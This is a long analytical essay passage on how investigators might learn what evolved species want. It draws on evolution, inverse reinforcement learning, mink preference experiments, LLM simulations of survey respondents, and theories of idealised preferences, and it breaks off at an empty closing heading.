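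Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They argue that humans may have appeared late because the Earth only became suitable for them late. Large, active animals need plenty of oxygen, for example, and the atmosphere lacked it for most of the planet's history. A transition may also seem to have happened only once because the other lineages that made it died out, or because the first to succeed kept others from making it.

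This last point does not explain Lineweaver's continents. Humans reached Australia and South America only in roughly the last 65,000 years, so they could not have blocked anything there before that. The argument about oxygen is stronger because it replaces a long series of lucky accidents with a physical cause that geologists can study.

The dispute affects how many species there are to study more than what those species want. Intelligent species could be common if Mills and colleagues are right, and a patient civilisation might find enough of them to compare. If Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are right, the civilisation would probably have no neighbours, and its simulations would rarely produce an intelligent species. The few species that do evolve could still want similar or different things. Passing through the same rare transitions might have given them similar bodies and societies, or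 each might have succeeded because of something peculiar to its own planet.

### Who survives and who spreads

Some species will shape far more of the cosmos than others, so investigators who care about what happens across it need to consider each species' likely influence as well as the values evolution produces. Oesterheld would give less weight to the values of civilisations that destroy themselves or choose not to settle space. He thinks such outcomes are likely, since humans see no sign of aliens.

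Survival and expansion could favour opposite traits. Suppose half of all telescope-building species are quarrelsome and half are peaceable. If 20% of the quarrelsome species and 60% of the peaceable ones survive the invention of powerful weapons, only a quarter of the survivors are quarrelsome. If 80% of the quarrelsome survivors but only 20% of the peaceable ones then settle other planetary systems, quarrelsome species make up 57% of those that expand. If every expanding species settles a thousand systems, the species that stay at home are 65% of the survivors but hold about 0.2% of all inhabited systems.

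All these percentages are invented, and nobody has good estimates to replace them. There is some reason to expect survivors to be cooperative, since war, engineered diseases, a damaged climate and exhausted resources all threaten species that cannot agree on limits. But a long peace might be dangerous too, because a culture that no longer has to struggle to survive could drift towards ideas that slow down science or leave it unprepared.

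*Alien Axiology* proposes a further filter. A species that crushes weaker ones invites the same treatment from a stronger one, so in the long run only cooperators should last. The argument works only if the stronger species learns how the aggressor behaved and cares. If civilisations rarely meet, an aggressor might conquer its neighbours and never meet anyone able to punish it.

When a species starts expanding could affect how much space it occupies more than its character does. A species that expands a hundred million years before its neighbours may take most of the space they would have used. If some kinds of life produce space-faring civilisations thousands of times faster than others, the fastest kind could end up with nearly all the space, even if slower kinds are found on more planets. The fastest kind would probably be made of carbon compounds in water, because both are plentiful and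 suited to complex chemistry. It would need a planet large enough to keep an atmosphere and small enough for large animals to move about.

Similar races take place within a species. One region industrialises first, one state or company there becomes the richest, and a small number of people decide what the first lasting settlements are like. Suppose the Tarn's spaceships all come from one wealthy valley where burrows compete for prestige. A survey that counted every Tarn equally would describe the species accurately but could be badly wrong about the settlements. The settlers also may not stay Tarn for long. Oesterheld expects some civilisations to copy their minds into computers, where easily copied minds could soon outnumber the rest. He also expects many long-lasting civilisations to build superintelligent AI, whose values might differ from those of its makers.

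If all these races strongly favoured the same traits, the species that matter most would be much more alike than evolved species in general. But nobody has measured how strongly any of the races selects for these traits, and a race that leaves a single winner would change the mix of traits far more than one that eliminates a quarter of the entrants. The traits that supposedly win, such as a love of science, efficient markets and skill at teamwork, also sound a lot like those of the countries and companies now leading on Earth. Oesterheld warns about the risk of just-so stories in biology, and the same risk applies to these economic arguments.

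A species' success in expanding also depends on only some of its traits. Expanding species probably have to be capable and organised, but they could hold any view that doesn't slow them down. Wanting to leave lifeless moons bare would slow a species down, because moons are places to settle and sources of material. If a fifth of evolved species want moons left bare, the share among those that settle the most moons will probably be much lower, so investigators would get a different figure if they weighted each species by the number of moons it settles instead of counting all species equally.

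## Can wants be read off behaviour?

Investigators who have found or simulated a species still have to work out what it wants. If they simulated a Tarn, they would have a complete record of its behaviour and could find out what it would do in situations that never arose. Computer scientists and animal welfare researchers have tried to infer wants from much poorer records. Their results suggest that better data would solve some of the difficulties but not the deepest one.

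### From choices to rewards

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and a program learns to act in ways that earn a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. The observer knows which situations the agent can be in, what it can do in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each next situation. Ng and Russell thought the method might reveal what a natural system is trying to achieve.

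Behaviour doesn't settle what an agent wants, even if the agent is perfectly rational. If a Tarn shares its grain every evening, a reward function that gives sharing 1 point and keeping 0 explains this, but so does one that gives sharing 100 points. So does one that gives everything 0, because sharing is then as good as any other choice. From the reward functions that fit, Ng and Russell chose the one that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains this as a second requirement, added to the requirement that the function fit the behaviour. It rules out the all-zero function, but it is only a convention for choosing, and nothing the Tarn did supports it.

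Many later methods assume that agents are *noisily rational*, meaning that they usually choose the better option but make random mistakes, especially when two options are close in value. This assumption works badly for people who make the same mistake repeatedly. If people often resolve to exercise and then do not, an observer using these methods will wrongly conclude that they prefer not to exercise, and more data will make the observer more certain of this.

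### Three Tarn who behave alike

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can learn about an agent's preferences without assuming anything about how rational the agent is. The paper divides an agent into a reward function, *R*, which represents what the agent wants, and a *planner*, *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer knows only the resulting *policy*, π, which lists what the agent does in every situation. Any planner and reward function for which *p*(*R*) = π could explain that policy.

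Suppose a Tarn's only choice is whether to share its grain or keep it, and it always shares. At least three explanations fit:

| How the Tarn chooses | Reward for sharing | Reward for keeping | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes the option it wants more | 1 | −1 | Shares |
| It takes the option it wants less | −1 | 1 | Shares |
| It shares whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Shares |

Someone who wished this Tarn well should help it share in the first case and stop it from sharing in the second. In the third case, it has no wants for them to serve.

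Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy π whatever reward function it receives, and that pair fits the behaviour perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show how large a loss this ignorance could cause. Whatever the observer does on the agent's behalf, the loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss. In the example, the worst possible loss is 2 points, the difference between 1 and −1. If investigators tossed a coin to decide whether to make the Tarn share or keep, they would expect to lose 1 point whichever the Tarn wanted, and no other plan guarantees a smaller expected loss.

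Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits their data, but simplicity cannot distinguish what a species wants from the exact opposite. Suppose the complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a Tarn that hates sharing and always does what it hates is then hardly more complicated to explain than one that likes sharing and does what it likes. A programmer can turn one explanation into the other by putting one minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner. The change is equally small however intricate the original explanation was.

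Simplicity may even favour the explanation without goals:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit can run one on the other and obtain the behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. The explanation without goals consists of that description and a brief instruction to ignore rewards, so it is about as short as an explanation can be.
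3. The correct explanation probably has to be longer, because it must also specify which choices were mistakes and how bad they were.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a Tarn's behaviour takes a million bits to describe. The explanation without goals adds 100 bits for the instruction to ignore rewards, and the correct explanation adds 5,000 for the facts about the Tarn's mistakes. A standard way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit. The explanation without goals then starts out 2⁴⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the correct one. Both predict everything the Tarn does, so no observation can change that ratio.

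The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people's wants would have to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems to affect chocolate more than wine. The conjecture is less convincing if a brain has one part that values outcomes and another that plans how to reach them. The shortest description of the behaviour might then include both parts, and the correct explanation would need few extra bits. But this reply does not help with the reversed Tarn, because the two minus signs would still add almost nothing to the length of the description.

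The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general, but an observer would already have to know the correct answer to design a language around it.

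### What more simulations can settle

Even a civilisation with plenty of computing power couldn't solve the problem by simulating the Tarn in more situations, because π in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already covers every situation. Suppose the investigators offer the Tarn poisoned grain with a warning label, and it refuses. The first Tarn refuses because it wants to live, the second because it wants to die and does what it wants least, and the third because refusing is on its list. All three would still behave identically if the investigators simulated a million more situations.

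More situations do solve a different problem, which arises even when the observer knows how the agent chooses. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that takes each action with a probability proportional to

exp(value / λ),

where λ is a known number that sets how random the agent's choices are. The value of an action includes both its immediate reward and the expected worth of whatever follows, which counts for less the longer the agent has to wait. Watching the agent in one environment cannot separate these two components. If there are *n* situations with *k* possible actions in each, the reward function contains *nk* unknown numbers. The agent's choices supply only *n*(*k* − 1), because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves *n* numbers undetermined.

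Observing a species in a second environment can help separate how much it values an action from how much it values the result. Suppose a Tarn can dig or rest, λ is 1, and digging leads to a warm chamber. The Tarn digs 88% of the time, so digging is worth 2 units more to it than resting. It might enjoy digging, or it might want the warmth. The investigators then block off the chamber, so digging leads to the same place as resting. If the Tarn still digs 62% of the time, digging itself is worth 0.5 units more than resting, and the chamber accounts for the other 1.5.

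Cao and colleagues prove the general version. If two agents share a reward function but live in sufficiently different environments, or discount the future at different rates, an observer can usually recover the reward function exactly, apart from a constant added to every score, which doesn't affect behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the condition that is easier to check in practice, and extends the analysis to three agents. Investigators studying real Tarn would have to hope that the two individuals wanted the same things, but in a simulation they could put copies of a single Tarn in both environments.

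An observer who can design the environments freely need not use many. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh give a method in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) for which the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of situations and ε is the error the observer will accept. With ε at 0.01, going from a thousand situations to a million multiplies that logarithm by only about 1.6.

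All these methods rely on knowing how the agent chooses. Suppose the digging Tarn favours what it dislikes, so that its probabilities are proportional to exp(−value / λ). The same 88% and 62% would then mean that digging is worth 0.5 units less than resting, and that the warm chamber lowers its value by another 1.5. The direction of each want therefore comes entirely from the assumption about how the Tarn chooses. The two environments determine the sizes precisely, but only for a given λ. If λ were 2, every value would be twice as large.

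### Looking inside, asking, and assuming

A civilisation that simulated the Tarn's brains could examine their brain activity as well as their behaviour. This would help to identify a Tarn without goals, because an animal that follows a fixed list has a different brain from one that weighs up outcomes, even if the two behave identically. The direction of a want is harder to see. The investigators might find a signal that strengthens whenever the Tarn is about to share, but they would have to decide whether it represented desire or dread.

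Natural selection would not settle what an animal wants, because it acts on what animals do. A lineage that wanted to starve, but always did the opposite of what it wanted, would leave as many young as one that wanted to eat and did so. The investigators could rule out this possibility by adopting the principle that a state counts as a want only if it draws the animal towards something. Most people would probably accept that principle, but nobody could derive it from brain scans alone.

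Oesterheld warns that even a complete model of an agent may not yield clear-cut values. Such a model might show that one system produces a resolution to exercise and another produces the failure to do it, but still leave open which system reflects what the agent wants.

Investigators who had replayed the Tarn's evolution could not safely assume that the Tarn want whatever selection favoured, or that their apparent mistakes are good strategies for the conditions in which their ancestors lived. Armstrong and Mindermann reject a similar idea for humans, because human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's. People who use contraception, for example, are not failing at something they want.

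The investigators could also ask a Tarn what it wants. Formally, this adds nothing, because speech is also behaviour, and a sufficiently odd planner could make a Tarn say the opposite of what it wants. Even subjects with no reason to mislead give unstable answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say about their own values, and that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risky choices, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A Tarn's account of its own mistakes might depend on where it grew up and what someone had just said to it.

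Armstrong and Mindermann suggest adding assumptions about what counts as a reasonable choice. They call these *normative assumptions*, because observation alone cannot supply them. Humans must already share some, since they often agree about when another person is being irrational. Even the weak assumption that Tarn usually get what they want in simple choices, such as between warm and cold bedding, lets the investigators rule out the idea that Tarn always do what they want least. Other researchers have assumed that people have particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and have inferred people's preferences and the strength of their biases at the same time.

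This is the most promising response to the theorem, and it makes the theorem less alarming, since hardly anyone would take the perfectly perverse Tarn seriously. The practical difficulty is telling a mistake from an unfamiliar want, for example when a Tarn sits alone in the snow for a week. Humans can judge each other's mistakes partly because they have similar minds, but an alien investigator couldn't rely on that similarity. Wrong assumptions can also lead the investigator to be confident in false conclusions. A Tarn that is good at choosing bedding might be very bad at foreseeing what a settled moon would be like, so its vote about the moon could be a poor guide to what it wants there.

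### What mink will pay for

Humans already try to find out what other species want by seeing what animals will work for. American mink on fur farms, for example, live in wire cages about 90 centimetres long. Opponents of fur farming argued that these mink were frustrated, because wild mink dive for prey and patrol territories one to four kilometres long. Others replied that farmed mink were healthy and bred well, and so must have adapted. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, tested these claims by making mink work for things that farms did not provide.

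A manuscript of the study, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes how eight males and eight females lived separately, each in a farm cage connected to seven compartments. One held a pool, 1.5 by 0.5 metres, with 20 centimetres of water. Five others held a raised platform, a box of hay to nest in, a plastic tunnel, toys such as tennis balls, and unfamiliar objects such as traffic cones, replaced daily. The seventh was empty, to show how hard a mink would work just for more space. To enter a compartment, a mink had to push through a one-way door. The researchers changed the weight on the doors every seven days and recorded visits around the clock.

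The researchers measured in four ways how much mink valued each of the seven compartments. The simplest measure was the heaviest door a mink would push. They also calculated its total effort and its *elasticity of demand*, which is how sharply its visits fell as the door got heavier. The last was *consumer surplus*, an economist's estimate of how much more a good is worth to buyers than they pay for it. The pool ranked first on all four.

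The European Food Safety Authority reviewed this evidence in *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*. It reports that the mink pushed an average maximum of 2,000 grams for the pool and 2,062 grams for food, but only about 1,300 grams for toys or the tunnel. According to Mason's conference abstract *Using economic techniques*, 2,000 grams is about what an average mink weighs. (The manuscript lists door weights of up to only 1.25 kilograms, which cannot be right if the average maximum was 2. The review says they went up to 3.)

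Mason and colleagues also shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50% when the mink had no food and by 34% when they had no pool, but it did not rise when they lost the hay box or the empty compartment. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on interpreting the animals' choices.

The comparison with food is weaker than it looks. The manuscript reports that the two rises in cortisol did not differ significantly, but it gives a test statistic of 2.47. With 14 animals, anything above about 2.16 would normally count as significant, so either the figure or the conclusion is wrong. Part of the rise without the pool may also reflect movement rather than distress, because cortisol helps to fuel activity and the mink whose cortisol rose most tended to be those that became more active.

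Other measures give different impressions of how much mink want water. In one study, young mink with permanent access to a pool spent an average of only nine minutes a day in it or at its edge, so ranking wants by time would put water near the bottom. Counting visits can mislead too, because mink visited less often but stayed longer when the price rose. *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals* therefore recommends the maximum price, which is less sensitive to how animals rearrange their time.

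In experiments the review describes, Steffen Hansen and Margit Jensen avoided this problem by giving mink a fixed two minutes with each reward. The mink worked as hard for a running wheel as for water. Free access to one did not reduce their demand for the other, so the two seem to satisfy different wants. The review concludes that water may appeal to mink more as something to explore than as somewhere to swim. Another clue is that mink in one study were using the water in under 1% of observations in summer and autumn, but in 9.5% when it was partly frozen. As with the Tarn's warm chamber, a second environment can help to show what an animal likes about something it will work for.

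Testing a want may also change it. Vinke (2008) concludes that swimming water is probably an incentive that creates its own motivation, not an innate need, and notes that some mink never use a bath. In another study, mink that grew up with a water bowl and then lost it for four months showed more repetitive behaviour and fur-chewing than mink that had never had one. Warburton and Mason (2003), in *Is out of sight out of mind?*, warn that seeing or smelling a resource during a test may alter how hard an animal will work for it. Investigators with simulated Tarn could start every test from the same saved copy so that one test didn't affect the next. They would still have to decide whether they cared about the wants of a Tarn that had never seen a pool or one that had.

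If mink needed open water as much as food, access to it should consistently improve their welfare, but the evidence is mixed. In one study, mink with a pool spent 10% of their active time on repetitive behaviour, compared with 29% for those without. Two other studies found no difference. According to the review, mink value open water, but it is unclear whether they need it for particular behaviours.

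Researchers can measure dislikes in a similar way. In *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, mice had to poke their noses into a dispenser more times each day to get plain water, while a bitter, sour or salty drink took a single poke. How long they kept making the extra pokes for water indicated how much they disliked the alternative.

These experiments all assume that animals work harder for what they want more. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and a very plausible one for food, water and bedding. But the method works only for things the experimenter can put behind a door. The investigators could not offer a Tarn a lifeless moon as a reward, so they would have to learn about its far values by asking it or by predicting what it would say.

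### Copies of a thousand people

Researchers have begun to test whether a simulated person gives the same answers as the real one. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person. They then compared its answers with the person's own answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

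The copies gave the same answer as the real person 69% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. When the participants repeated the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time. Park and colleagues divide 69 by 81 to get a score of 0.85. Copies given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so most of the score did not depend on the interview.

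The copies also took part in five psychology experiments. Effect sizes in the copies and in people had a correlation of 0.98, but this falls to about 0.75 across four of the experiments when the fifth, in which the human effect was 9.45, is left out. Some effects were also much larger in the copies than in people, including one that was 2.97 in copies and 0.33 in people.

In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and looked more closely at such distortions. Copies with both an interview and a person's survey answers matched that person 73% of the time in a sample of 200, compared with 80% for the people themselves. Copies that knew only demographic facts matched the person 61% of the time, but matched a simulation with no information about the person 75% of the time. When they knew little about someone, in other words, they tended to fall back on a generic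 answer. More information reduced most of the distortions without removing them:

| Measure | Demographic facts only | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Typical size of experimental effects, relative to real people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

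If simulated Tarn had the same faults, they would agree with each other too often, and their opinions would fit too neatly into political camps. A civilisation could predict the average opinion on moons fairly well and still badly underestimate how many Tarn dissented.

The copies were least accurate at predicting people's actions. Participants played five economic games for real money, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which one player decides how much to give another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions of the copies with the most information were off by an average of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everybody would have been off by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The copies were too inclined to maximise their earnings. Training a smaller model on the participants' own data corrected this but made the copies contribute too much. Interviews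 may reveal the values people express without showing how they behave when generosity costs money. A civilisation that relied on such copies to find out whether a species cooperates could get the wrong answer even if the copies reproduced the species' opinions well.

Predictions for whole groups are closer, partly because the task is easier. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares simulated and real distributions of survey answers. On new questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. Assuming that every group answers like its country as a whole gave an error of about 5.6%, so the simulation improved on this very crude method by only about one percentage point. It did better at predicting the direction of differences between groups, scoring 84%, against 77% for a statistical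 model based on demographic facts.

### Simulating minds that are not human

These language models had learned from a huge amount of human writing before they were given any interviews. An investigating civilisation could train similar models on the Tarn's writing if it could reach the Tarn, but it would have no such writing from an unknown species. Its models might then default to the wants of whoever wrote their training data, much as Park's copies defaulted to a generic American.

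The 2026 forum essay on the cosmic host reports early signs of this in current models, and a follow-up describes the tests. The models read 30 stories about possible futures, some based on science fiction and others on myth. For each story, they chose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering, and following the norms of a cosmic host. They chose first without special instructions and then with a long statement of principles that gave a cosmic host a 90% chance of existing.

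Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cosmic option 7% of the time without the statement, and only three percentage points more often with it. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose more, from 18% to 35%. When the models ranked the options, nearly all of them usually put the cosmic one last. They also discussed the subject at length in open-ended conversations, where even Gemini justified its most cosmic proposals by how well they would help human civilisation survive.

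The evidence is thin because the researcher ran most tests only three times. The tests also measured only what the models favoured, and a model might understand an alien's wants perfectly but still choose human welfare because its developers trained it to. Gemini's larger shift may not reflect an alien point of view either. Gemini moved even further, by 25 points, when the researcher removed everything about aliens and simulations from the statement and left mainly abstract principles for choosing policies. That version also left out an instruction to prioritise preventing suffering, which may explain part of the difference.

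A better test would have a known answer. Researchers could ask a model what an animal will work to get in an experiment with unpublished results, then compare its predictions with what the animals do. If the model's mistakes consistently leaned towards what a human would want in the same cage, those mistakes would measure how strongly it was anchored to human wants.

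## Which wants count, and how would many species' wants be combined?

Suppose the investigators overcome these difficulties and can predict what any Tarn would say or do. One Tarn would vote today to settle the moon. After a year of learning about moons, she would vote to leave it bare. After a thousand years of reflection, she would want something that no living Tarn could understand. All three predictions are correct, so the investigators must decide which of these wants they should act on. If they study many species, they must also decide how much weight to give each one.

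### How far to idealise

The best-known proposal for idealising preferences is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which describes what a superintelligent AI should do on humanity's behalf. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. Yudkowsky calls taking box A Fred's *decision* and having box B his *volition*.

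For harder questions, Yudkowsky would work out what people would want if they knew more, as in Fred's case, and thought faster, so that they noticed simpler ways of getting what they were after. They would also be closer to the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill a man he hates, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Finally, people would have matured together, because someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would become a different person.

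Yudkowsky names three ways such an extrapolation can go wrong. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The Tarn's view after a year of study is at a short or medium distance from her present one, but her view after a thousand years is so distant that she could not recognise it as hers. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much the result contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not offered one.

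A population's extrapolated wishes are coherent where many members' wishes strongly agree and few oppose them. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so if 60% of people have a weak, muddled preference and 10% have a strong, clear one against it, the 10% might prevail. Yudkowsky also wanted distant wishes to count for more in preventing actions than in requiring them. If there were an 80% chance that people's far-future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow, he thinks that might be a good reason to stop people from destroying all the cheesecake, but not to make them fill their lives with it. By the same reasoning, the Tarn's possible future love of bare moons would be a reason to keep some bare, but a poor reason to demolish settlements. Later in the essay, he has second thoughts about building these rules into the starting procedure, because they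 could make its mistakes harder to correct.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a simple mathematical simulation, could die out completely. It is hard to say whether the hunter would share the scientist's curiosity if he knew more, or whether that curiosity is just what a different person wants. Yudkowsky recognises that a hunter-gatherer would need years of education before he could say how an AI should work, and that versions of him with slightly different histories would probably give different answers.

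How far to idealise depends partly on why the investigators want to know. If they expect to meet the Tarn soon, they need to predict the Tarn as they are. If they hope to cooperate with distant agents whose choices resemble their own, Oesterheld argues that they should count all and only the preferences that guide an agent's actions, whether or not they are moral preferences. An agent uses these preferences to decide whether to help others, so it wants others to serve them.

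Investigators who simply want to help the Tarn have the most reason to idealise, but also the most reason to be cautious. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily accept once it was explained, because people predict each other badly and are too keen to interfere when they believe it is for someone's own good. An advanced civilisation might predict much better, but that would not make it less keen to interfere.

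### Does the order of the arguments matter?

Moral arguments can change people's wants without giving them new facts. Oesterheld worries that which position someone settles on may depend on the order in which they hear the arguments, because they may resist any that come after they have settled. That person would have several idealised preferences, with no basis for choosing between them.

He cites an experiment in which Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented professional philosophers with pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. Someone can save them by pushing a hiker in front of it, or by flipping a switch that sends it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. Schwitzgebel (2015) reports that 73% of the philosophers who read the pushing case first rated the two actions as morally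 equivalent, compared with 54% of those who read the switch case first. The philosophers then considered the doctrine of double effect, which many take to imply that pushing is worse because it uses a person's death as a means. Of those who had read the pushing case first, 46% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of the others. Expertise did not seem to reduce the effect of order. Among philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics, Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reports that 75% rated the actions as equivalent when the pushing case came first and 50% when the switch case did.

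Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects in a larger follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They told half of them to consider arguments on both sides and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion as much as it affected those who said they didn't. But the effect on general principles disappeared. Philosophers endorsed double effect 59% of the time after reading the switch case first and 62% of the time after reading the other case first, a difference well within chance. The evidence that order changes judgments about particular cases is therefore much stronger than the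 evidence that it changes principles.

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that a shift between cases can be rational, because people may learn something from the first case that bears on the second. Schwitzgebel replies that experts would learn little new from such familiar dilemmas. He agrees with them, though, that one short experiment is unlikely to change a philosopher's opinions for long. The experiments are therefore limited evidence about idealisation, because they show that judgments vary between occasions, while Oesterheld's worry is about people who settle on a position and stay there.

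Investigators with a simulated Tarn could test for that. They could start a thousand copies of her from the same saved state, give each the same twenty arguments in a different order, and let them reflect for years. If nearly all the copies ended up wanting the moon bare, the order would not matter much. If 600 wanted it bare and 400 wanted it settled, and further discussion changed none of their minds, she would have no single idealised preference about the moon. Yudkowsky calls this kind of disagreement spread, and the investigators would still need a rule for handling it.

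### Letting the Tarn choose the method

A natural answer is to idealise the Tarn in the way they would want. Most people would welcome a warning about poisoned water, but nobody wants to be idealised by a text that hypnotises its readers. Oesterheld would therefore follow each agent's own preferences about idealisation. Yudkowsky similarly proposes that a person's volition should reflect only the desires they would want it to reflect.

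This condition rules out some bad methods, but the investigators cannot start with it. If they ask a Tarn how to idealise her, they must decide whether to ask her as she is today or after some reflection, and her answers may differ. Yudkowsky accepts that some procedure has to come first. He hopes that a reasonable one would replace itself with whatever people prefer, but he acknowledges that different starting procedures might lead to different end points, each of which looks best by its own standard. This doesn't trouble him much, as long as all the end points are good places to live. Investigators who want to know what the Tarn really want have more reason to worry, because their answer would depend partly on which starting procedure they chose.

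Investigators could also idealise others towards their own views without noticing, because they know the arguments for those views best and find them the most convincing. A mother might reason that everyone would put her son first if they knew him as well as she does. Oesterheld, who cares a great deal about the suffering of wild animals, gives himself as an example. He is tempted to think that environmentalists who understood this suffering properly would support intervening in nature, or even destroying habitats. An environmentalist could just as easily decide that Oesterheld would want nature left alone if he spent enough time admiring it.

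The investigators can check for this by asking whether they would let a civilisation with the opposite values use the same method on them. If they would add a thousand hours of lectures on the beauty of bare moons to the Tarn's education, they should be willing to sit through a thousand hours on the joys of settlement. A method that gives each side's best arguments equal time would pass this test more easily, but the investigators would still have to decide which arguments are best.

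### Wants for distant things

An answer about the moon can depend on how distant the question seems, as well as on reflection. Many people who support legal cannabis would be uneasy if their daughter started smoking it regularly. Oesterheld explains such differences with *construal level theory*, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. According to the theory, people think concretely about things that are close to them and abstractly about things that are unlikely or distant in time, space or social relation. These people judge the policy by its general features because it seems distant, but when they consider their daughter, who is close, they think about concrete details such as the smell in the hall.

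Other evolved species may also think both concretely and abstractly, because each is useful. An animal about to dig up a root needs details, while one planning for a distant season has to ignore most details and keep track of what will still be true by then. Trope and Liberman link abstract thinking to making tools, farming and living in large groups. The Tarn, who prepare for winters that last thirty years, would need it as much as any species. But this argument is about how species think about distant things, and it doesn't show what they want to happen there.

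Some experiments suggest that people's wants may change when they think abstractly. In research that Oesterheld cites, putting people in an abstract frame of mind weakened their preference for loyalty, authority and purity. Other studies found that they gave more weight to whether a result was desirable and less to whether it was practical. Oesterheld thinks neither abstract nor concrete thinking is better in general, and finds good moral arguments of both kinds. The second result might only mean that people are more hypocritical when nothing is at stake, and abstract thinking also makes them overconfident. Many agents might also object if someone idealised their values in a way that removed the difference between the two.

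The main difficulty for a survey is that distance and abstraction do not always go together. A vivid film of families on the moon can make the moon feel close, so a Tarn who watches it may answer from her near values. If the investigators ask her only a one-line question about it, she may answer from her far values. They should ask in both ways and report both answers.

The research that comes closest to measuring human far values is *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013). In its eight studies, a total of 595 people imagined society in 2050 after some change. Depending on the study, people had limited climate change, the law on abortion or marijuana had become more relaxed, or a religious group had gained power. Participants rated how the future society would differ from today's in its problems (such as crime), its development, and its people's values and character. Bain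 and colleagues then compared these ratings with how willing the participants were to support or oppose the change now.

Only expectations about whether the change would make people warmer and more moral, which Bain and colleagues call benevolence, were consistently linked to people's attitudes. Expectations about crime, technology or wealth mattered in some of the studies or not at all. The team used meta-analysis, a way of combining results statistically, to find what the eight studies had in common, according to Raw Story's *Scientists find visions of a benevolent future society motivate reform* (2013). If the pattern holds for distant places too, a Tarn might care more about whether the moon's settlers would be kind than about whether the moon is bare.

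The studies had an average of only 74 participants each, and five of the eight were about religion. Participants might also have valued good character because they expected it to make people happier, and Oesterheld points out that nobody asked them how much overall welfare they expected. A devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim could both want a more moral society but mean very different things by it. The studies also concerned the participants' own society in 2050, less than forty years away, so applying the results to an alien moon would be a large extrapolation.

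Oesterheld lists four other studies with similar findings, three of them co-authored by Bain. They cover other areas of policy and do not repeat the original eight studies, so they suggest that the pattern is fairly general but do not directly confirm the first results. He treats the findings as an illustration until more replications appear. He also counts competence as part of benevolence, whereas Bain and colleagues mean only warmth and morality. This difference matters because participants expected a more atheist society to be more competent but less friendly.

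### How exact must the answer be?

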